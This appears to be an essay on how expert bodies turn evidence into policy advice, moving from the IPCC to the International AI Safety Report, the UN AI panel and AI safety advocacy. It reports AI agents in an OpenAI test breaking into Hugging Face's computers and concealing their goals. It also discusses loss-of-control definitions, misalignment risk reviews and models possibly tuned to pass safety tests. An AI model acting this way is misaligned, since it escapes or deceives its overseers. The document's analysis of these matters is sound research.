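Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired Working Group III, opened the Berlin discussion by comparing scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators who choose the route. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) developed this idea into a model for environmental assessments.

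*A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, a summary from the Potsdam climate institute (PIK), describes a model in which assessors set out several policy pathways, each with its goals, means and likely side effects. They should also examine how each option would affect other aims, such as food security and reducing poverty. If an option would do serious harm, people should reconsider the goal as well as the means. This resembles Habermas's third model, in which people revise their goals as they learn what is possible.

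If governments wanted to keep warming to 1.5°C, one pathway might remove CO2 from the air by growing crops that absorb it, burning them for energy and burying the emissions. Another might involve closing coal plants sooner, and a third might rely on people in rich countries flying less and eating less meat. An assessor could report that the first would take farmland and raise food prices, the second would put miners out of work, and the third would restrict how people live. Someone who cared most about hunger might reject the first. If all three looked worse than a little more warming, governments could reconsider the limit.

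This is more useful than a list of options because it shows which values would lead someone to prefer each route. It is also harder to keep to in public. When the 2014 summary came out, Edenhofer said there was "a clear message from science" that avoiding dangerous interference with the climate meant moving away from business as usual. The statement is conditional, but it relies on a judgment about what counts as "dangerous", which the burning embers diagram was meant to leave to governments.

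### Havstad and Brown's objections

The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown have called the panel's claim to neutrality extremely misleading. They think misunderstandings of it have damaged the panel's image, and they propose interpreting "neutrality" in a way that fits the panel's actual work.

Brown (2017) describes another chapter by the two on inductive risk and "deferred decisions" in climate advice. Mapmakers claim to defer decisions by leaving the choice of route to politicians, but they cannot defer everything. Before a minister sees a pathway, modellers must decide how quickly solar power will get cheaper, how much weight to give to people living in 2100, and which results to discard as implausible. The minister has no time to revisit all of these choices. Assessors can reduce the problem by pointing out the few assumptions that would change which pathway looked best, though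 picking these takes judgment.

Brown and Havstad argue more generally, in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, that a public institution like science has to trade authority against autonomy. The panel's approval sessions look like such a trade, because authors let governments edit their summary and governments endorse the findings in return. If so, the panel can't expect to have both the full authority of an intergovernmental body and the full independence of a university.

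### Which pathways reach the map

Critics also object to the choice of pathways, many of which come from computer models that calculate the cheapest way to reach a target. After the 2014 assessment, Oliver Geden and Kevin Anderson criticised modellers for relying on a technology that was still speculative, burning crops for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. They thought the modellers were telling policymakers what they wanted to hear, that the target was within reach despite the lack of political action.

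Mahony describes the worry that such pathways can become self-fulfilling. The technology has since appeared in national policy scenarios, although it may be unproven and lack public consent. The social scientists Beck and Oomen argue that the panel has been a "corridor-maker" as well as a map-maker, because it narrows the possible routes to those its models favour. Most models also assume continued economic growth, so policymakers see few pathways in which rich countries consume less.

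The panel can cite its own rules in its defence. It assesses published research rather than producing its own, and its authors must describe differing views. The 2014 summary expressly recommended no option. A scenario shows what would follow from certain assumptions, not what anyone ought to do. Mahony calls the inclusion of these pathways a "laudable attempt" to keep options open. Leaving them out would have favoured people who thought the target was already lost.

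These points are a better defence against the charge that the panel prescribes policy than against the charge that it is biased. If governments ask how to limit warming to 1.5°C, and if modellers then publish the cheapest routes and the panel reports them, a single technology can seem indispensable even though nobody recommended it. The panel could reduce this effect by listing the options that nobody has modelled.

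### New scenarios and the next assessment

Newer scenarios make the meaning of the 1.5°C limit more important. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that in the most ambitious of them, warming peaks at around 1.7°C, with a 50% likelihood. Pathways that return to 1.5°C by 2100 depend on removing large amounts of CO2 from the air. The Global Carbon Project estimates that new removal methods, which exclude planting trees, currently offset about 2 million tonnes of a year's fossil emissions, or less than 30 minutes' worth.

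A pathway that exceeds 1.5°C but returns below it by 2100 meets the limit if the limit applies only in 2100, but not if it means never exceeding 1.5°C. The difference matters because people could die in heatwaves while warming is above 1.5°C, and modelling cannot show which meaning governments should adopt.

The top of the range is also in dispute. JPI Climate says the spread of solar and wind power has made the highest-warming scenarios less plausible. But Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, points out that emissions are now above all the main new baseline scenarios, including the one labelled "High". A short overshoot does not refute a scenario that runs to 2100. Still, someone designing a sea wall needs to know about unlikely disasters, and removing an extreme scenario too early could be a much worse mistake for them than keeping it too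 long.

Governments have also argued about when the next assessment should appear. In Hangzhou in early 2025, they approved outlines for its three main volumes but could not agree on a timetable, and they failed again in Lima that October. Many wanted the volumes finished before the UN's 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others said that hurrying would exclude researchers from developing countries. The United States did not attend the Hangzhou meeting and announced in January 2026 that it would leave the panel. Choosing either timetable would not amount to recommending a climate policy, but with the slower one, governments might have to complete the 2028 review without the new findings.

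## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel on AI

The climate panel takes six or seven years to complete an assessment, which is too slow for AI. Two newer groups assess AI about once a year, and both promise not to prescribe policy. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is a United Nations (UN) panel of 40 experts. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

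### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit asked for a shared assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many tasks. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), reviews evidence published before December 2025. The team also publishes shorter updates between editions. The second update to the 2025 edition (Bengio et al., 2025) covers technical safeguards and risk management.

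More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report and had full discretion over its content. Specialists, companies and civil society groups commented on drafts, as did advisers nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, even though American companies build many of the leading AI systems.

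The 2026 International AI Safety Report states that it "does not make specific policy recommendations", which leaves room for general ones. Its section on cyberattacks concludes that "policymakers must therefore strike a careful balance", which should include supporting open research that helps defenders and limiting the spread of attack tools. This is a policy recommendation, though one so vague that few people would object to it.

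### From findings to options: biological weapons

The section on biological and chemical weapons shows how the writers usually proceed. They report striking findings and then say what limits them.

| Finding | Limit the writers give |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at solving problems with virology lab procedures | Making a weapon also takes equipment, regulated materials and difficult practical work |
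| In a study reported by the AI company Anthropic, AI without safeguards gave substantially more help than the internet alone on tasks standing in for weapons work | Earlier studies found little or no effect, and larger ones are needed |
| Researchers used AI to design a significantly modified virus | The virus infects bacteria, not people |

Treaties and national security laws make it hard to test the danger directly, so researchers measure how much AI helps with harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether these tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills.

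The International AI Safety Report then lists possible responses. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, leave data on pathogens out of training, or restrict access to the riskiest tools. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Governments can improve disease surveillance and reduce the spread of infections indoors, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. The report also gives the weaknesses of these options. For example, people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. One study it cites found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

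The International AI Safety Report ends its discussion of biological tools by leaving policymakers to choose between restricting openly available tools and actively supporting them for beneficial research. This is normatively light advice in Birch's sense. But the report does not estimate how much each option would reduce the risk or how much medical research it would hold back. A minister who would restrict the tools if the chance of a serious attack were above some level cannot tell whether it is. The report acknowledges this gap, which is better than inventing a number.

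The International AI Safety Report is less careful about a decision that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made in 2025. The companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. That is a low standard of evidence, which the companies could justify by inductive risk, since a missing safeguard might lead to many deaths. Yet the executive summary mentions the decision under a heading about growing "real-world evidence" of risks. The decision is evidence of what the companies feared and what their tests could not exclude, which is weaker than evidence that the models would help someone build a weapon.

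### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say they want to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to find out what harm these systems do. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. Between May and July, during a test at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People stopped them, so the breach does not refute the report's judgment. But a minister who consulted the 2026 edition that August was relying on evidence that was at least eight months old and predated the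 breach.

Describing the situation as a dilemma doesn't in itself favour precaution, since it names a danger on each side, but the report describes the two dangers unevenly. The executive summary calls the danger of acting early "ineffective interventions" and the danger of waiting "potentially serious negative impacts". The introduction adds that early measures could be harmful, but it gives no example, such as a rule that delays a useful medicine.

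The UN panel uses the same term, citing the safety report, but its wording favors early action more strongly. In the executive summary of its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that by the time evidence exists "it might be too late". The summary does not mention the harm that a hasty rule could do.

The dilemma is not by itself a reason to act early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of AI system has a 20% chance of needing a new rule, and that a year of research would settle the question. A permanent rule would do 10 units of harm if it turned out needless. A temporary rule, which lapses after a year unless the danger proves real, would do 2 units.

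| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Wait a year, if a real danger would do 15 units of harm in that time | 0.2 × 15 = 3 |
| Wait a year, if a real danger would do 60 units of harm in that time | 0.2 × 60 = 12 |
| Temporary rule now | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |

Waiting is better than a permanent rule only if the harm comes slowly enough to stay below 40 units during the year. The temporary rule is best whether the harm comes slowly or fast, but only if governments would really let it lapse, which is why the worry about entrenching bad measures matters. Governments can also choose rules that produce the missing evidence, such as requiring companies to report incidents.

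Precaution plays a clearer role in deciding which side has to prove its case. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that Bengio said, when the report was published, that "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. That is true, but science can guarantee very little about any powerful technology. An opponent of regulation could answer, just as truthfully, that science has not shown that such a catastrophe will happen. Choosing which statement should guide policy is another judgment about inductive risk.

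### Choosing the risks and the experts

The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves these out and focuses on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues give two good reasons: policymakers most need help where the science is least developed, and the UN panel would cover broader concerns.

Even so, the change affects what readers take "AI safety" to mean. Researchers can already document the harm done when a biased program unfairly refuses someone a loan. It is less certain that a novice could use AI to build a biological weapon, but such a weapon could kill many people. Concentrating on the second kind of harm gives more weight to severity than to certainty, which is a defensible choice but not one that any finding about AI requires.

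The choice of experts matters too, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that people should treat AI as a normal technology. The International AI Safety Report says that some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention.

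Readers on both sides could object to that wording. Someone who thinks the fear of losing control is overblown could complain that a full section on a hypothetical risk makes it seem well established. "Some experts" could also sound like a routine academic disagreement to someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility. The report could partly answer both objections by stating how many experts hold each view and which findings would change their minds. It does say that they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will use them.

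Bengio is blunter when speaking for himself. Before the 2026 edition came out, he said "we can't be in total denial about those risks", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Their term runs until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The members come from all the UN's regions, with two each from the United States and China, and serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

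The panel's job is to summarise existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and to write shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, so governments had excluded autonomous weapons, one of the most disputed uses, before the scientists began.

The panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. The report covers many subjects that the 2026 safety report leaves out, including children's rights, the environment and languages that AI handles badly. In Tigrinya, for example, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The next annual report is due in time for a second meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel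 on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

The UN panel follows its non-prescriptive rule less strictly than the International AI Safety Report does. It writes that existing forums for discussing AI are too patchy, that "more sustained processes are needed", and that a UN-based platform is a promising option. It also suggests that a global AI fund proposed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres may help poorer countries. These may be good ideas, but a UN panel that favours UN solutions should at least compare them with the alternatives.

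At the launch, Guterres urged leaders to act on the evidence "together, and without delay", according to remarks published by the United Nations. As a political leader, he is free to recommend action. But the preliminary report lists areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs and whether rules on AI work in practice, so the evidence gives leaders little guidance on which action to take.

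### The Hugging Face brief and its critics

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, about the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September 2026. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty as evidence of safety.

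The panel and the safety report define "loss of control" differently. The safety report, by Bengio and colleagues, defines it as a situation in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face breach does not qualify, because people stopped it. The panel's brief defines it as a situation in which humans cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system. The breach might qualify under that definition, because stopping a system once doesn't show that people can do so reliably. Both definitions are reasonable, but the broader one makes the danger look closer. As with deaths from COVID-19, readers need to know which definition each claim uses before they compare them.

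Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that OpenAI failed to supervise its own test, and that the panel wrongly treated a question of corporate liability as a technical one about how models behave. They think the panel was too alarmed about machines escaping control and too lenient with OpenAI.

The press release supports part of their criticism. The panel acknowledged that the immediate lesson was about neglected "basic cybersecurity practices", but described the agents' own goals and concealment as the "more insidious and grave concern". Both causes can be real, since a company can be careless with a model that also behaves badly. Which is graver depends partly on whether one worries more about this breach or about what more capable agents might do later. That judgment also affects the choice of remedy, because liability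 law gives companies a reason to take care, while research on training might make the agents less likely to attack.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a similar complaint about the preliminary report. The panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who design and train them. Salvaggio thinks this attempt at neutrality is political, because governments may copy the definition into policies that overlook developers' responsibility. The word "erases" in his title is too strong, since the panel also writes that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage where the panel blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". But his warning about the definition is reasonable, because lawmakers are more likely to copy a definition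 than a passage deep in the text.

News reports can also present an assessment as a recommendation. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) described the brief as a call for action. The headline was fair, because a member of the panel had said in the press release, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones."

### Independence from governments

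Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but they can't edit or veto the findings of either AI group. They can still influence the AI groups in other ways.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments' role in choosing experts** | Nominate advisers, who do not control the text | Appoint all 40 members through the General Assembly |
| **Governments' role in the text** | Their nominees comment on a draft | No power to approve findings |
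| **Administrative support** | The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | UN staff |
| **Limits on subject matter** | Writers chose to focus on emerging risks | General Assembly excluded military uses |

The safety report depends more on a single government, Britain, which supplies part of its secretariat and owns the copyright. The UN panel depends on governments collectively for its members and mandate, and received money from Germany, Japan, Spain and a philanthropic fund.

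Governments argued about how independent the UN panel should be. Tony Oweke negotiated for 134 developing countries, and in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* he writes that these countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke warns that too much government involvement damages scientists' credibility, while too little can make their findings irrelevant to policy. No government has to endorse what the UN panel writes about AI, so governments can ignore it more easily than a climate summary they have approved.

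Independence from companies is harder to achieve. Governments largely agreed that the UN panel needed it, yet four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 safety report. Both groups have a reason to involve people from these companies, because the companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems. The UN panel complains that the test data governments' experts see is mostly what developers choose to share.

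The two groups are not fully independent either. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the safety report. A minister should therefore not count agreement between the groups as two separate confirmations.

Bengio also campaigns for action. Two days after the UN panel published its brief, he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He is entitled to argue for what he believes, and he did so under his own name. But a listener may not know whether he is reporting what 40 experts agreed or giving his own view, especially when both concern the same incident. He could say which of his claims come from the panel and which value judgments are his own.

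## How AI safety advocates move from evidence to recommendations

Before he spoke to the Security Council, Bengio had signed three public statements about the dangers of AI. The first, in March 2023, called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The second, a single sentence released two months later, warned of extinction. The third, in October 2025, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people at almost all mental tasks.

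### The three public statements

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about risks from powerful technologies, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the labs would not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on sale.

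The signatories stated more of their values than most petitioners do. They wrote that labs should develop powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that this confidence must increase with the size of the potential effects. Rudner had made much the same point about drugs and belt buckles. They also wrote that unelected technology leaders should not decide whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The letter's main gap was empirical. The signatories wanted labs and outside experts to spend the pause agreeing on safety protocols, but did not explain why six months would be long enough.

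The second statement was a single sentence and much vaguer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability and proposed no policy. This allowed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building the technology, to sign beside Geoffrey Hinton. The aim, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to "open up discussion".

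The press release was less precise, with a headline that put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had compared the priority of the risks, not their size. Someone could want governments to work on both dangers while thinking nuclear war is far more likely.

The October 2025 statement was the most demanding. In it, the Future of Life Institute asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this was not a call for a temporary pause. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

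Asking for both conditions improves on "follow the science" because it gives the public a say that scientists cannot exercise for them. But the scientific condition also contains a value judgment. If 95 of 100 researchers agreed that the chance of disaster was below 1%, people could still dispute whether that met the standard of "safely". The institute also said that AI tools could help solve pressing problems, which suggests that a ban would sacrifice few benefits. The statement does not address whether less powerful tools could provide the same benefits, which is an empirical question.

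| Statement | Empirical claim | Demand | Missing premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause letter, March 2023** | AI that rivals people at many tasks can pose profound risks | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Why six months would help, and why the delay would be worth it |
| **Extinction statement, May 2023** | AI could cause human extinction (implied) | Make reducing the risk a global priority | How likely extinction is, and what to do about it |
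| **Superintelligence statement, October 2025** | Superintelligence could be catastrophic (in the accompanying text) | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | How safe is safe enough, and why the danger outweighs the lost benefits |

### Four parts of an argument for regulation

A complete argument for regulating AI has four parts:

1. **Observed result.** What happened in a test or in the world.
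2. **Forecast.** What will probably happen next, with and without the regulation.
3. **Acceptable level of risk.** How much danger people should put up with for the sake of the benefits.
4. **Recommended action.** What someone ought to do.

An AI safety advocate's recommendation depends on an observed result, a forecast, and the level of risk the advocate considers acceptable. New evidence can correct the result and the forecast, but the acceptable risk is a value judgment.

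A dispute over Anthropic's safety shows how much evidence alone can settle. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the chance that the company's models would cause a catastrophe. On misalignment, it argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from misalignment the company already knows about is low. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low". Its previous report had rated it "very low", according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

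METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that the risk had indeed been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but redacted nothing.

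Under the four-part division, the weakness of Anthropic's evidence is an observed result, and the low risk is an estimate about the models of July 2026. That estimate is a poor basis for forecasting the risk from their successors, because the models' limited capabilities are the reason for reassurance most likely to disappear. A government that accepted everything in the review could still choose among very different policies.

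| Policy | What someone would have to add to METR's findings |
|---|---|
| Let Anthropic carry on as before | The remaining risk is worth taking, and the next models will not be much more dangerous |
| Require better evidence and give outside evaluators more access | Knowing more is worth the cost to companies |
| Stop training once models reach a set level of capability | Evaluators can tell when that happens, and the risk beyond it would be too high |
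| Stop training now | Capabilities could jump before anyone noticed, and even a small chance of that is too much |

Nobody can honestly cite this review as evidence that Anthropic's July models were about to cause a catastrophe, or that the company's safeguards had made them safe.

Whether a low risk is acceptable also depends on how often people take it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the industry produces 20 such models a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

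1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095, or about 10%

A company could be right that its own model adds little risk even if a government is right to worry about the industry as a whole.

Companies choose some of the thresholds themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a model can cross an early warning threshold before it poses a high risk. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is largely an empirical question, but Anthropic decided where to set this one. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its policy changes.

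A threshold also does little unless someone has promised to act on it. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, criticised Anthropic for dropping commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be sensible when the science is changing quickly, but it lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable after it has seen the result.

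### From a forecast to a pause

On 5 November, METR also published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, used the estimate to argue for a pause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, set out most of their reasoning, and the argument goes roughly like this:

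1. Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. *(Empirical estimate, from METR)*
2. Unless companies deliberately slow down, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. *(Forecast)*
3. Companies are not on track to make such an AI pursue the goals they intend. *(Forecast)*
4. If it has the wrong goals and they use it to build its successors, people will be in an extremely bad position. *(Forecast, with a value judgment in "bad")*
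5. A pause would reduce this danger. *(Empirical, mostly unstated)*
6. Reducing the danger is worth what a pause would cost. *(Value judgment, unstated)*
7. Therefore it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. *(Policy recommendation)*

The group puts AI's effect at a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress. One way to get this figure is to apply the 80% to the doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. For that range, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4 times, so the first premise is much less certain than it appears when stated as a single number.

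Outsiders also can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues called METR's assessment their biggest single source. They supported it with several other calculations, which mostly gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Some of those calculations also used the estimate or data from Anthropic.

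The group acknowledged that less than three months earlier, it had estimated less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November, even under its fastest model. A result that unlikely is a good reason to revise a forecast, but also to be cautious about the revised model. The forecasters admitted they could not yet say with confidence why the old model had failed.

The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments imposed a pause and the AI it predicted for 2027 did not arrive, that would not refute the forecast. Similarly, the Imperial College team's figure of 510,000 deaths in Britain assumed no measures to control COVID-19, so the actual death toll did not refute it.

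The missing value judgment is easier to accept here than in the argument for closing schools, because hardly anyone wants people to lose control of AI. The argument's difficulties are therefore mostly empirical, including whether a pause would work. Rival countries might continue in secret, or companies might spend the time building better chips and advance faster afterwards. But values still matter when the danger is uncertain. Two people who agree that the chance of disaster is 5% could still disagree about whether avoiding it is worth delaying a cure for a disease by several years.

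### Warnings in court

Two days after the AI Futures Project's update, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

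Such warnings are better evidence than they would be from a competitor, because executives usually have little reason to call their own products dangerous. They are still weaker evidence than a test result, since an executive can exaggerate a product's power to impress investors. A warning also does not establish that development should stop. Altman and Hassabis agreed in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, but they could say they are reducing that risk by developing AI carefully.

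Amodei makes a defence of this kind in a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted. He argues that a company at the forefront of AI can show how to build it responsibly and so raise standards across the industry. That is an empirical claim about how other companies behave, and a critic can test it by checking whether they copied Anthropic's safeguards. The nonprofits can fairly answer that even if the claim is true, the executives have still decided for everyone else how much risk is acceptable.

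California courts have used several tests of unfairness, one of which weighs a practice's usefulness against its harm. A judge who applied that test to AI would have to decide how much possible benefit justifies a chance of catastrophe, so neither side could win on the facts alone.

### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Opponents of regulation often say that AI policy should be based on evidence. Hardly anyone disagrees, but the claim can mean that governments should use the best available evidence, or that they should not act until the evidence reaches a high standard.

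Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticised the demand for a high standard of evidence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s had called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argued that the evidence about AI is lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers can study familiar, easily measured harms more readily than new ones. Governments that act only on documented harms will neglect the others, even if those turn out to be worse.

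The historical comparison shows that industries can abuse a call for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one is acting in bad faith. An important difference between the cases is that by 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction.

To address the lack of evidence, Casper and colleagues proposed 15 goals for regulation that would help produce more, such as independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

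Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) took a more favourable view of evidence-based policy in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, but made similar proposals. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterwards, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, and legally protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also acknowledged that policy depends on politics and economics as well as evidence.

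People who disagree about extinction can support most of these measures, since they only have to agree that knowing more is worth a modest cost to companies. But if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a reporting law passed next year might not produce useful statistics until after companies have automated their own research. Someone who expects progress to take decades can wait for those statistics. People therefore disagree about how much evidence governments need partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

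More reporting would not be enough without better methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the tests they report. Cotra doubts that outsiders can usefully audit companies' claims while those claims depend on judgment that nobody else can inspect.

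### Why a demand for proof is a value judgment

When nobody can prove whether something is safe, what happens depends on who has the burden of proof. In the United States, a drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but a furniture maker can sell a new kind of chair without presenting trial results. Both rules are reasonable because an untested medicine could kill many people, while an untested chair is unlikely to. The superintelligence statement treats AI like a medicine, while someone who opposes regulation until AI has caused serious harm treats it more like a chair.

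Demanding near-certainty before regulating can hide a strong value judgment. Under the threshold rule from the debate over inductive risk, a person who won't regulate until a danger is 95% certain is acting as if a needless regulation would be 19 times as bad as a missed danger, since 19/(19 + 1) = 95%. That ratio might be right for a ban that would destroy an industry to prevent a minor nuisance, but it is much harder to defend for a reporting requirement that might help prevent a mass-casualty attack.

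The same reasoning applies to people who demand proof of safety. Someone who would ban a technology because of a 1% chance of disaster is treating the disaster as 99 times as bad as a needless ban. Many people would think that ratio too low if the disaster were extinction. But a ban also has victims, such as patients who would have benefited from a discovery, and they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident.

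Cotra's point about methods makes the choice more important. If researchers cannot yet measure the risk well, they cannot prove that superintelligence would be safe or dangerous. Until they can, a rule that requires proof of danger would let companies continue, while the rule proposed in the October 2025 statement would stop them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's opposing view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made one of the most detailed cases against drastic restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations need time to adopt new technology and adapt to it. They expect people to keep control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative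 of the risks they discuss.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning policies such as better cybersecurity and incident reporting that help society cope with whatever goes wrong. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also support gathering evidence, which overlaps with the other proposals, and Narayanan was one of Bommasani's co-authors.

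*AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) objects to any use of estimates of the chance of extinction in policy. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency and no accepted theory from which to derive one, so the estimates mostly reflect people's intuitions. The paper also argues that a government should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg had opposed the early lockdowns on similar grounds.

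Their disagreement with advocates of a pause is mostly about facts, but not entirely.

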